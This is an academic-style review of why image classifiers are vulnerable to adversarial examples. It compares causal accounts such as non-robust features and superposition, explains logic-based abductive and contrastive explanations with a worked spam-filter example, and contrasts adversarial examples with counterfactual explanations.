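One experiment in the review bears on two accounts. If the boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, a classifier that cannot use those directions should be more robust. Izmailov and colleagues removed the features that varied least, and robustness barely improved. Removing features with low mutual information, presumably those that reveal little about the label, helped significantly. This counts against low variation as the main cause. It also seems hard to reconcile with the idea that fragile features are useful, because the features that mattered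 were poor predictors. However, if the researchers scored each feature separately, they would have missed patterns spread over many features that each predict almost nothing alone.

Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, 2021) sort the hypotheses by the kind of perturbation. One group concerns perturbations made for a single image, and another concerns universal perturbations, which fool a network on most images. A third group covers non-robust features and other sources, such as limits on computation. They judge that many hypotheses fail to generalise and that the rest often conflict. For example, some studies find a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on new data, while others find that the two improve together.

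Zhang and colleagues studied universal perturbations by comparing a network's logits for different inputs. The logits for an attacked image correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and only weakly with those for the clean image, so the perturbation evidently influenced the network's output more than the photograph did. That fits the idea of non-robust features, but it also fits a perturbation built from leftover starting weights, which can work on every image too.

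*A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* (Xu, Lu and Wang, 2025) discusses four hypotheses: low-probability pockets, linearity, examples that lie off the data manifold, and the manifold's own geometry. It describes some of these as controversial and lists why adversarial examples transfer between models as an open problem.

### What each account predicts about transfer

Suppose networks A and B are both nearly linear around an image. An attacker makes a perturbation of length ε along A's gradient, which forms an angle φ with B's gradient. If B's margin is d, the perturbation also fools B when

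cos φ > d/ε

With ε = 0.5 and d = 0.1, a cosine of 0.2 is enough for the perturbation to fool B. Only 4% of the perturbation's squared length then lies along B's gradient, and the other 96% may be specific to A. Chance would still not produce this much agreement, because two random directions among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.018. Transfer therefore requires some common cause, but the two networks may have little else in common. The formula also fits the results of Szegedy and colleagues, whose perturbations fooled a second network much more often when they were enlarged.

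The accounts differ about what the common cause is.

| Account | When a perturbation should transfer |
|---|---|
| Near-linearity | When both networks approximate the same linear classifier |
| Tilted boundary | When the boundaries tilt the same way, as they should if the tilt improves accuracy |
| High-dimensional geometry | No prediction, since a short distance to an error does not determine its direction |
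| Leftover starting weights | Only when the networks started from the same weights |
| Preference for small weights | When the networks learned from the same kind of data, whatever their starting weights |
| Predictive patterns | When the networks learned the same patterns, often with the same wrong label |
| Superposition | When the networks arrange their features in similar ways |

### Transfer between real networks

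The evidence is clearest against the explanation based on starting weights, since perturbations transfer between networks that started from unrelated weights. Remnants of the starting weights could still explain the part of a perturbation that does not transfer.

The agreement between Goodfellow and colleagues' deep network and their linear classifier suggests that linearity explains some of the transfer between models. But transfer also occurs between very different methods. Serban and colleagues describe experiments by Papernot and colleagues in which linear models, support vector machines and decision trees were all vulnerable to examples made for one another, while deep networks resisted such examples somewhat better. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds and has no gradient. It mainly shares its training data with a linear model, which favours the accounts that trace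 transfer to the data.

The data can't fully explain transfer, though. Liu and colleagues found that transfer was inconsistent even between networks that shared an architecture but differed in other design settings. Su and colleagues found that an attacker could use transfer to identify the architecture a hidden model was based on, which would be impossible if every architecture learned the same patterns equally well.

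Attacks that aim at a particular wrong label are a harder test. If a perturbation contains patterns of the target class that all networks use, a second network should give the target label too. Liu and colleagues found that on ImageNet, untargeted attacks transferred easily, but targeted ones usually did not produce the target label in a second network. Su and colleagues also found that targeted examples did not transfer between architectures. These results contradict the simplest version of the predictive-pattern account, though they predate 2020 and better attacks may transfer the target label more often.

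A weaker version of the explanation is still possible, in which the second network recognises the target's pattern but gives it too little weight for the target class to score highest. A network trained from scratch on such images can learn to give the same pattern a large weight, which would explain why the experiments with wrong labels succeed where targeted transfer fails. The agreement on wrong labels that Goodfellow and colleagues reported is less informative than it looks, because their attack could produce whichever error was easiest. Two networks that both confuse 4s with 9s will often make the same mistake for that reason alone.

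Ilyas and colleagues tested their account more directly. They trained several architectures on wrongly labeled adversarial examples made for one network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the easiest to fool with that network's perturbations. Shared predictive patterns would produce this result, but an architecture that resembles the first network might score high on both measures for other reasons, such as similar inductive biases.

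Tramèr and colleagues asked how many perpendicular perturbations can each fool a network on the same image. This number, which varied with the architecture, roughly estimates the dimension of the region of adversarial examples. By Akhtar and colleagues' summary, the work concluded that these regions are high-dimensional and that adversarial examples transfer between classifiers because their regions intersect. High dimension alone would not make the regions overlap beyond the starting image. If an image lies at distance d from a linear classifier's boundary, at most (ε/d)² perpendicular perturbations of length ε can each cross it, or 25 if ε is five times d. Two flat 25-dimensional spaces placed at random through the image in 3,072 dimensions meet only at that image, so if the regions of two networks overlap further out, something must have aligned them.

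More recent work focuses on how similar the networks' internal representations are. Stevinson and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 that attribute limited transfer to differences in representation, and one by Wiedeman and Wang (2022) that reduced transfer by decorrelating features. Wiedeman and Wang's study comes closest to an intervention, but the superposition and predictive-pattern accounts both predict its result. Both accounts also fit the poor transfer that Li and colleagues found between networks trained in different ways. The networks may have arranged their features differently, as the superposition account would suggest, or learned different features, as the predictive-pattern account would. Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in their synthetic task, not between their image classifiers.

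Raw transfer rates can also be misleading. Demontis and colleagues found that the rate depends on the size of the target's gradients, with simpler or more strongly regularised models harder to fool. In the formula above, such a target has a larger margin d, so the same perturbation fails against it even at the same angle. The rate also depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues obtained better transfer by relying on the gradient that flows through a network's residual connections. A success rate alone therefore combines the effects of at least the target's margin, the choice of attack and the angle between the gradients, and only the angle bears directly on a shared cause.

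### The accounts and the facts

The next table compares the accounts with six of the facts. "Derived" means the fact follows from a proof or calculation in a simplified model. "Intervention" means someone changed the supposed cause and the effect changed as predicted. "Compatible" means the account is consistent with the fact but did not predict it in any detail. "Contradicted" means the fact shows that the supposed cause cannot be the only one. A dash means the account does not explain the fact.

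| Account | Small changes are enough | Perturbations look like noise | Transfer | Robustness costs accuracy | Robust models are easier to read | Networks learn from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | Intervention | Compatible | Compatible | — | — | — |
| Tilted or dimpled boundary | Intervention | Intervention | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| High-dimensional geometry | Derived | — | — | — | — | — |
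| Leftover starting weights | Intervention | Derived | Contradicted | — | — | Contradicted |
| Preference for small weights | Derived | — | Derived | — | — | Derived for random labels |
| Predictive patterns | Intervention | Compatible | Derived | Derived | Derived | Intervention |
| Superposition | Intervention (toy) | Compatible | Intervention (toy) | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |

The table has no column for the harmlessness of random noise because nearly every account in which the boundary is close and fairly flat predicts it. The first column hardly separates the accounts either, since each was first proposed to explain the fact in that column. The accounts differ mostly in the transfer column and the last column.

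The interventions vary widely in quality. Those supporting the boundary explanation used linear classifiers on handwritten digits, and those supporting the starting-weights explanation used digits projected onto a few directions. The interventions for near-linearity and predictive patterns are closer to ordinary practice. The first used enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, and the second used a filtered training set. Superposition has successful interventions only in toy models, because accuracy under attack hardly changed in the narrow-layer experiment on image classifiers.

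Predictive patterns have the strongest row in the table, but they may not cause most adversarial examples. The entries show whether each proposed cause can produce a given fact, not how much of the classifier's fragility it produces.

### Scoring by a hypothesis's own supporters

Gorton and Lewis use a table of six phenomena to support the view that superposition could in theory explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of. The six are that adversarial examples exist, that they look like noise, that they transfer between models, that adversarial training is difficult, that it makes models more interpretable, and that networks can learn from attacked images with wrong labels. The table has a column for superposition but none for rival explanations, so readers can't tell from it whether another explanation would do equally well.

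Some of the entries are also conditional. For example, the entry on the difficulty of adversarial training explains that difficulty only if robustness requires less superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote more cautiously in 2022 that superposition "could arguably predict" transfer.

They explain learning from wrong labels by saying that the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. Much of this comes from the predictive-pattern account, but it can work. In the earlier example with 100 features that each overlap the target by 0.2, the strongest attack raises each of the 100 by about 0.09ε and the target feature by 0.45ε. A new network could learn the label's correct meaning from the increase in the target feature, though the other features would mislead it.

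The researchers who propose a hypothesis usually decide which facts it covers, and they have an obvious reason to count facts that are only compatible with it as explained by it. The same bias can affect how they describe rival hypotheses. Stevinson and colleagues present linearity, non-robust features and boundary geometry as accounts that superposition refines or complements. They may well be right, but supporters of those accounts could describe superposition as one detail of theirs.

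Some of the evidence in the debate over whether adversarial examples are "bugs" or "features" fits both views. Transfer between networks doesn't settle the question, because networks that learn from the same pictures may pick up the same bug. The drop in accuracy from adversarial training doesn't settle it either, since any strong constraint on a network might lower its accuracy. The experiments with shifted labels, however, favour features. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples show that bugs exist too, though he had to add a special term to the attack to isolate them.

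This is weak evidence that ordinary adversarial examples are mostly features, because an ordinary perturbation can transfer even when only 4% of its squared length is shared. The other 96% could consist of bugs, and a transfer experiment would not reveal them.

### Rivals and accounts that can hold together

Several of the accounts describe different stages of one process, so evidence for one does not count against the others. The data could contain many weak but predictive patterns, and a preference for small weights could lead the network to use all of those patterns at once. The decision boundary would then be tilted towards the data, and the network's near-linearity would make it easy for a gradient attack to cross the boundary.

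Two explanations conflict when they predict different results from the same change. The predictive-patterns and superposition explanations differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a pattern is non-robust because of how it relates to the label in the data and what the attacker may change. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the network's answer. Researchers could test these explanations against each other by training networks on identical pictures while forcing them to arrange their features differently. If the networks were equally robust to changes in a given feature, the arrangement would matter little.

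The accounts also differ on where adversarial examples lie. Under the dimpled-manifold model, they should lie just off the data manifold. Stevinson and colleagues expect the same of attacks that exploit superposition, because natural images do not activate features in the combinations that the attacker needs. But classifiers also make errors on the manifold, as they do on the concentric spheres, so it would be useful to measure how common each kind of error is in a given network.

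### What a controlled comparison would need

A comparison would have to change one supposed cause at a time in networks that are otherwise alike. This is difficult because most changes affect several causes. Huang and colleagues, for instance, reported in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. This seems to count against superposition if narrow layers pack their features more tightly, but the networks also differed in depth, and a deep network might spread its features over more layers.

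Testing one cause at a time can also miss a cause that matters. As Stevinson and colleagues point out, an attack finds whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. Suppose one defect puts an error at distance 0.2 from an image and an unrelated defect puts another at 0.3. Repairing only the first moves the nearest error only to 0.3. Repairing only the second leaves the nearest error at 0.2, so anyone who tested that repair alone would wrongly conclude that the second defect does not matter.

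Defects can also combine. If a classifier's score is 1 and two defects give it slopes of 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions, the combined slope is 5 and the margin is 0.2. Removing the steeper slope raises the margin to 0.33, and removing the other raises it to 0.25. Neither repair alone makes the classifier robust, but both together would. In this linear case, the squared slopes add up to the square of the combined slope, so the steeper defect accounts for 64% of the total and the other for 36%. Researchers could apply the same calculation to a real network wherever they can separate the directions, for example into those in which the training data vary substantially and those in which the data barely vary.

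The experiment should therefore combine the changes, for example by training networks with ordinary or small starting weights, on original or filtered images, and with loosely or tightly packed features. Each of the eight combinations needs several training runs and similar accuracy on clean images. To test transfer, some pairs of networks should share starting weights but not training images, and others should share training images but not starting weights. If leftover starting weights explain transfer, it should occur only in the first kind of pair, whereas the accounts based on data predict it in both.

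The outcome is also hard to measure. An attack gives only an upper limit on the margin. Formal verification can give a lower limit, but Serban and colleagues cite work by Salman and colleagues in which the two limits differed by up to five orders of magnitude. Some changes to a network hide its gradients without making it robust, and these would look like improvements if the network were tested only with a weak attack. The comparison would need strong attacks of several kinds, and networks small enough for verification to check at least some of the results.

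The largest obstacle is still that nobody can control how much superposition there is throughout a real image classifier. Artificial images with known features would avoid this problem, provided they were complex enough that networks trained on them developed the same weaknesses as networks trained on photographs.

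## What an adversarial example proves about a decision rule

An adversarial example supports some conclusions about a classifier, whatever caused the error. Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" and a slightly altered copy "guacamole", although a person still sees the same cat. Any property that the two images share, such as pointed ears, can't be sufficient for the answer "cat", because the altered copy has it too and gets a different label. The altered copy also doesn't look like guacamole, so neither that property nor any other it lacks can be necessary for the answer "guacamole".

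These conclusions are negative knowledge, which here means knowledge of what a decision rule fails to require or wrongly responds to. The network can classify an image as "guacamole" even if nothing in it looks like guacamole, and it responds to a faint pattern that should make no difference.

A single adversarial example proves that the pixel values left unchanged were not enough to guarantee the original answer. How much this tells us depends on how many values the attack changes. If changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image stops the classifier from answering "cat", then the other 3,069 values do not guarantee "cat", which is a strong statement. An L∞ attack usually changes nearly every value, so the same reasoning tells us almost nothing. But if the attack changes each value by at most 8/255, its success shows that knowing every value to within 8/255 is not enough to determine the answer.

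Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that any classifier of real-valued inputs that gives at least two answers will give different answers to some inputs that are arbitrarily close together. On a straight line between two inputs with different answers, the answer has to change somewhere, and the points just before and just after the change form such a pair. The existence of such a pair is therefore not enough to prove a defect. In the paper's simplest example, a linear classifier of one number switches its answer at about 0.6946. At the training point 0.7, any change smaller than 0.0054 leaves the answer the same, but at the switching point an arbitrarily small change can alter it.

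Tests on sampled images therefore can't show that a classifier is robust everywhere. Izza and Marques-Silva go further and call results that declare networks robust at sampled images "necessarily incorrect". That doesn't follow if the result is only about those images, as a robust accuracy score is. Every boundary must pass between some pair of similar inputs, so an adversarial example is evidence of a defect only if we also judge, independently of the classifier, that the two images deserve the same label.

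### What one example leaves open

A single adversarial example doesn't show which part of the change to the input caused the misclassification. An attacker who altered a thousand pixels may have needed to alter only ten.

An adversarial example doesn't show how common a classifier's errors are, because the attacker searched for an error instead of drawing inputs at random. Other photographs might have no misclassified images close to them.

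An adversarial example does not show why the classifier fails. The perturbation may contain a predictive pattern or exploit a quirk of one network, and a single image is not enough to tell which. Nakkiran had to use other networks to distinguish the two cases.

Logic-based explanation can give an exact answer to the question of which changes mattered, at least for small classifiers.

### Sufficient values and sufficient changes

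Logic-based explanation treats a classifier as a mathematical function and works out what follows from its definition. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) contrasts this with popular methods that offer no guarantees and can explain a refused loan in a way that is equally consistent with approval.

Let κ be the classifier and v an input with the answer c. An abductive explanation is a set X of input positions for which

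κ(x) = c for every input x that has the same values as v in X

A contrastive explanation is a set Y for which

κ(x) ≠ c for at least one input x that has the same values as v everywhere outside Y

Abductive and contrastive explanations must also be minimal sets, meaning that removing any member would make the set fail its condition, though other sets with fewer members may exist. An abductive explanation shows why the classifier assigned this label, and a contrastive explanation shows why it didn't assign some other label.

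The values that differ between an image and its adversarial example always satisfy the condition for Y, so they contain at least one contrastive explanation. They may also include unnecessary changes.

Suppose a filter marks a message as spam if (A and B) or C, where A means the sender is unknown, B means the message contains a link, and C means it mentions a prize. A message with all three signs is marked as spam. Changing the values of A, B and C for this message has the following effects.

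| Values changed | New A, B, C | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1 | Spam |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | Spam |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | Spam |
| A and B | 0, 0, 1 | Spam |
| A and C | 0, 1, 0 | Not spam |
| B and C | 1, 0, 0 | Not spam |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | Not spam |

The contrastive explanations are {A, C} and {B, C}. The abductive ones are {A, B} and {C}, since fixing the values in either set guarantees "spam" whatever the other values are. Changing any one value leaves the answer the same, so someone who tested the values one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

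Suppose an attacker changes all three values and we want to know which changes were necessary. If we restore A first, the message is still classified as not spam, so we leave A restored. Restoring B or C as well would make the classifier label it spam again, so we are left with the changes {B, C}. If we start by restoring B, we end up with {A, C}. More than one set of changes can therefore be a correct answer, and the order in which we restore the values determines which one we find.

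*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives an example with the same structure but five inputs. The rule never uses the two extra inputs, so they appear in none of the explanations.

### How all the failures together give the reasons

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the abductive and contrastive explanations of an answer determine each other. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares a member with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. The result is called hitting-set duality because a set that shares a member with each of several other sets is a hitting set.

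In the spam example, {C} overlaps both {A, C} and {B, C}, because both contain C. The set {A, B} also overlaps both, because A is in the first and B is in the second. Neither {A} nor {B} is enough alone, because {A} doesn't overlap {B, C} and {B} doesn't overlap {A, C}.

If we hold fixed none of the values in some contrastive explanation, they can all change, and so can the answer. If we hold fixed at least one value from every contrastive explanation, the remaining values never contain a complete one, so no change to them can alter the answer.

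Ignatiev and colleagues derived the result from a theorem that Reiter published in the 1980s for diagnosing faulty systems. They list the facts about the input (A = 1, B = 1, C = 1) and add the false statement that the answer is not "spam", which makes the list contradictory. A smallest set of facts that contradicts the false statement is an abductive explanation. A smallest set of facts whose removal ends the contradiction is a contrastive explanation.

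A complete list of contrastive explanations therefore gives every positive reason for the answer, but the reasons derived from an incomplete list can include false ones. If we have found only {A, C}, the smallest hitting sets are {A} and {C}, but only {C} is a real reason for the answer. We can test {A} by holding A fixed and looking for a change to B and C that alters the answer. The message (1, 0, 0) is not spam, so {B, C} is the missing contrastive explanation. The candidates are now {C} and {A, B}, and both pass the test. Algorithms that list all the explanations work similarly. They propose a set, check it and use each failure to improve the next proposal.

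The complete list of explanations can be very long, even for a rule that can be stated in one sentence. Suppose a filter marks a message as spam if it has at least 10 of 20 signs, and a message has all 20. Any 10 signs form an abductive explanation and any 11 form a contrastive one, so there are 184,756 abductive explanations and 167,960 contrastive ones.

The explanations also apply to only one input. For the message (1, 0, 0), which the first filter does not mark as spam, the contrastive explanations are {B} and {C}, and the only abductive explanation is {B, C}. Describing the whole rule would require explanations for many inputs.

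Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had published a different duality in 2019, between global explanations and counterexamples. A global explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees an answer for any input that has them, such as "C = 1" for spam. A counterexample is a set of values that guarantees a different answer, such as "A = 0 and C = 0". The two must give at least one feature different values, because otherwise some message would match both and get two answers. Such a counterexample doesn't have to be close to any particular input, so we can learn little about small perturbations from the 2019 result.

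### Explanations within a distance

The definitions so far let a free value change by any amount, so an attacker could completely paint over the free pixels of a photograph. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) adds the condition ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε to both definitions, so that only inputs within the usual perturbation limit count, and proves that the duality still holds. If there is no adversarial example within ε, there is no contrastive explanation, and the abductive explanation is the empty set because nothing has to stay fixed.

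The limit can change the explanation considerably. One of their examples is a rule with three real-valued inputs that gives the answer 1 if

0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃

At the point (1, 1, 1), a large enough change to any one value changes the answer, so the abductive explanation contains all three. If the absolute changes can total at most 1, holding x₁ fixed is enough to guarantee the same answer, because x₂ + x₃ can then reach only 3 and would have to exceed 4 to change it.

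A larger limit can also make a contrastive explanation shorter. Suppose two values are both 1, and the answer changes if both fall to 0.5 or if either falls to 0, but not if only one falls part of the way. The contrastive explanation contains both values under an L∞ limit of 0.5, but under a limit of 1, either value alone is a contrastive explanation.

To compute an abductive explanation, Huang and Marques-Silva use a robustness checker, a program that decides whether an adversarial example exists within ε when certain values must stay fixed. The procedure is as follows:

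1. Start with every value fixed.
2. Free one value and ask the checker whether an adversarial example now exists.
3. If one exists, fix the value again. Otherwise leave it free.
4. Repeat for each of the other values.

The values that are still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation. To find a contrastive explanation, we instead start with every value free, fix them one at a time, and free a value again only if fixing it leaves no adversarial examples.

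The checker has to find an adversarial example whenever one exists, but a gradient attack can miss one. If it does, the procedure for abductive explanations will free a value that matters, and the resulting guarantee will be false. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore keep the value fixed if the checker runs out of time. The final set of fixed values still guarantees the answer, although it may be larger than necessary.

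Contrastive explanations are less affected when an attack misses an error. We leave too many values free, but we still have an adversarial example that changes only those values. An ordinary attack can therefore prove that the fixed values don't guarantee the classifier's decision, while proving that they do requires a search that rules out every exception.

### How large a network the methods can handle

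Earlier methods for exact explanations could handle networks with about 20 ReLU units. Huang and Marques-Silva computed abductive explanations for 45 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. These networks have only five inputs, so an explanation took five calls to the checker. They allowed up to 80 minutes for each call, and checking took longer with the larger of the two distance limits they tried.

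Because images have many more inputs, Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, used binary search to test groups of pixels together. This saves calls only if the explanation is short. For one MNIST network whose explanations averaged 186 pixels, binary search needed an average of 1,235 calls, more than one for each of the 784 pixels. Binary search also exceeded a four-hour limit on every image for three of the five networks tested. Their improved method, SwiftCXp, runs up to 30 checks in parallel and finished on every image.

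| Network | ε | Pixels changed by the first adversarial example | Pixels in the contrastive explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected | 0.08 | 49% | 66 | 91 seconds |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.08 | 59% | 186 | 588 seconds |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.15 | 72% | 572 | 933 seconds |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 99% | 130 | 18 seconds |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.15 | 99% | 216 | 68 seconds |

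The first adversarial example for the small MNIST network changed nearly 400 pixels, most of them unnecessarily. For the convolutional network, nearly all of the changed pixels stayed in the explanation.

### Computing cost

Finding an explanation can be hard even for classifiers that people consider easy to read, such as decision lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that finding one abductive explanation for a decision list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

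Marques-Silva replies that problems that are hard in theory are often manageable in practice. Modern programs for logical satisfiability routinely solve formulas with millions of variables, and fast methods exist for explaining decision trees and some other classifiers. In the experiments with decision lists, finding every explanation was usually feasible.

This answer works well for rule lists and trees, but less well for image classifiers. The networks in the table are small, and the images are far smaller than an ImageNet photograph. Faster robustness checkers would help, since the explanation algorithms can use any checker that meets the requirements.

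### Explanations too large to read

A person can't learn much from a list of 572 pixels, even if the list is exactly correct. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that people can't reason with so many items at once.

The problem may be unavoidable for the kind of rule that many accounts of adversarial examples describe. For example, a linear classifier might give all 784 pixels of a digit the same weight. If the L∞ limit is four times the image's margin, and we ignore the limits on brightness, an attacker has to change just over a quarter of the pixels. Any 197 pixels form a contrastive explanation, and any 588 form an abductive one. There are about 10¹⁹⁰ contrastive explanations, and none is more informative than another. If the L∞ limit were barely larger than the margin, the attacker would have to change every pixel. This may be why the explanations for the convolutional network were so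 long.

One possible remedy is to score each pixel by the share of contrastive explanations that contain it. In the spam example, C would score 1, and A and B would each score ½. Izza and Marques-Silva computed such scores for images, using 100 explanations per image. If an image has far more than 100 explanations, the scores may depend on which ones the search finds first.

Marques-Silva's review describes another remedy, accepting a set of values that gives the same answer for most inputs that share those values instead of all of them. If each sign in the spam example is equally likely to be present or absent, then fixing A = 1 gives "spam" in three cases out of four. A person might prefer this shorter explanation to an exact one. Huang and Marques-Silva doubt that practical methods for computing such explanations will scale to deep networks.

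### Inputs that never occur

Under the definitions, every combination of values counts as possible, including images of pure noise. Some of the values that an explanation fixes may therefore serve only to exclude inputs that no one will ever see.

Researchers can add constraints that exclude such inputs. Suppose that, in the spam example, a message contains a link exactly when it mentions a prize, so B and C are always equal. The change {A, C} is then impossible, which leaves {B, C} as the only contrastive explanation. The abductive explanations become {B} and {C}, so B is now a sufficient reason, although the rule has not changed.

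Such constraints are easy to state for a form with a few fields, but nobody can write a formula that separates natural photographs from all other images. One alternative is to estimate the distribution of inputs from data. In their 2023 paper, Izza and Marques-Silva object that such an estimate rests on a tiny part of the input space, and that an unlikely input is still possible. They also know of no clear way to build a distribution into an automated reasoner.

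Excluding unnatural inputs makes sense if we want to know how a classifier treats ordinary photographs. But an attacker can submit any image, and many adversarial examples may lie off the data manifold. If we excluded everything off the manifold, we would also lose what we could learn from those examples about the decision rule.

### From one changed input to a region

A contrastive explanation guarantees only that at least one changed input gets a different answer. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends this guarantee to a whole region of inputs. The method starts from a contrastive explanation and a changed input that gets a different answer, then computes an abductive explanation for that input. The paper proves that there is always an abductive explanation that includes all the changed values.

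The spam filter's rule, (A and B) or C, classifies the input (1, 0, 0) as not spam. Changing B to 1 gives (1, 1, 0), which is spam. {A, B} is an abductive explanation for the new answer, so keeping A and B at 1 gives "spam" whatever the value of C. Changing C to 1 gives "spam" whatever the values of A and B. The same method could show which values in an adversarial example are enough to produce the wrong label.

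They tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular data sets with 7 to 60 features. For ensembles of decision trees, it took an average of 2.1 seconds per prediction. On average it changed about two features and held eight others fixed. A more thorough method, which lists all the changed inputs closest to the original, failed to finish within five minutes for 428 of the predictions. For one prediction where it did finish, it listed 17,697 inputs.

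For neural networks, the region was narrower. The method again changed about two features, but it had to hold about 21 others fixed. The data sets averaged only 27 features. The networks had hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and at most 1,121 trainable parameters, so the experiments do not show whether the method would work for image classifiers.

An adversarial example also raises the question of why the network answered "guacamole" and not "cat", which is more specific than why its answer changed. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) define several versions of the question "Why P but not Q?" in propositional logic. Their approach computes and compares causes for both P and Q. Contrastive explanations with the fewest possible members are a special case of this approach, which they have implemented for logical formulas.

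## When a perturbation can be read as an explanation

A bank can explain why it refused a loan by naming a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter and colleagues proposed such counterfactual explanations in 2017 for people affected by automated decisions. An adversarial example also contains a change that reverses a model's answer, but people can rarely learn anything from looking at that change. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) ask why the two differ in this way when nearly the same calculation produces both.

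### Two versions of one problem

Let f be the model, x the original input and x′ the changed one.

| | Counterfactual explanation | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Original input x | A loan application that f refuses | A photograph that f labels correctly |
| Minimise | d(x, x′) | d(x, x′) |
| Subject to | f(x′) = "approve" | f(x′) = a chosen wrong label |
| Typical distance d | Sum of the absolute changes, each divided by the usual spread of that value | L2 or L∞ |

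In both fields, researchers often replace the strict condition with a penalty and minimise

d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y′)

where y′ is the answer they want, d′ measures how far the model's output is from it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

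Wachter and colleagues knew about the similarity and thought that the choice of distance partly explained the different results. Suppose a loan score rises by 2 for each unit of income and by 1 for each unit of savings, and the applicant needs 4 more points. The change with the smallest sum of absolute values is 2 units of income alone, which makes a short explanation. The smallest L2 change is 1.6 units of income and 0.8 of savings. Minimizing L2 in an image likewise spreads the change over thousands of pixels.

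Browne and Swift reply that a change to only a few input values can be just as baffling. Su and colleagues altered a single pixel, which in most cases was enough to make a network give at least one wrong answer. Wachter and colleagues also argued that adversarial images are not "possible worlds", because no camera would produce them. But people often edit images, and some adversarial images still fool a network when printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

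Browne and Swift argue that the difference is whether the thing that changes means something to people. Applicants know what an income is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to them. A counterfactual that named race or gender would also explain a decision, even if it only gave people a reason to reject the decision. On this view, explaining an image classifier requires meaningful quantities inside the network. If one unit reliably responded to hubcaps, we could say that the network would have classified the image as "car" instead of "building" had that unit been more active. Such units seem to be exceptions. Researchers have found one that responds to several kinds of sports ball, but another responds to cats, foxes and cars.

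### Misclassification and closeness

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) doubts that the two can be told apart by whether the changed features mean something to people. A loan applicant might trick a bank's model into approving her by claiming two more pets than she has. This is an attack, even though the number of pets is as easy to understand as income. Images can also have understandable counterfactuals, such as one that turns a handwritten 6 into a 5 by changing the line at the lower left.

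He proposes these definitions instead:

- A counterfactual is an input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) for which d(x, x′) is as small as possible.
- An adversarial is an input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) < ε, to which f gives a label other than the true one.

A perfect digit classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two definitions differ. Given an image of a 3, the closest image that the classifier labels "9" is a counterfactual. It isn't an adversarial example, because the image really is a 9.

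Closeness matters because a counterfactual should contain no unnecessary changes. Suppose a higher income alone would get the loan approved, but the explanation also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. The applicant would wrongly conclude that gender contributed to the refusal. An attacker has no reason to avoid unnecessary changes, and may even prefer a larger change because examples further beyond the boundary transfer better to other classifiers.

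The same input can be both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example, and image classifiers usually misclassify the closest counterfactual. According to Freiesleben, this happens because training photographs cover a tiny part of the input space and the classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be one the classifier handles unreliably.

We can use these definitions to judge whether a changed input is an error, but not whether people can learn from it. Changing the number of pets is both an attack and an excellent explanation, because it reveals that the model responds to something irrelevant. Freiesleben reintroduces meaning when he defines a counterfactual explanation as a presentation of a counterfactual that a person can understand. His account is compatible with Browne and Swift's because the two address different questions.

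Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example also requires a true label, which not every task has. Browne and Swift point out that a loan decision creates its own outcome, and no independent fact could make the decision correct. Freiesleben accepts that an input without a true label cannot be an adversarial example.

He adds that even a clear counterfactual describes only the model. If an applicant takes five years to raise her income, the bank may then refuse her because of her age.

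### Reading a pattern as an artefact

Browne and Swift look for explanations in terms that people already understand. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests another possibility in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Scientists can learn to use a pattern that means nothing to the eye if they know how it arises. His argument has these steps:

1. Some patterns that fool networks also predict the labels of new photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues' experiments indicate. They are therefore not just noise.
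2. A predictive pattern need not be a property of the thing in the photograph. It can be an artefact, which the processing method produces in a regular way from its input. A lens flare shows where a light source is and how bright it is, but the lens helps to determine what the flare looks like.
3. Deep networks may well produce artefacts of their own. Early image generators left checkerboard patterns in their pictures, and researchers traced them to the step size of one operation.
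4. People who know an artefact's origin can correct it or use it safely. Photographers don't mistake a flare for an object, and engineers found ways to reduce the checkerboards.
5. We should therefore find out how the networks' patterns arise before we either trust them or discard them.

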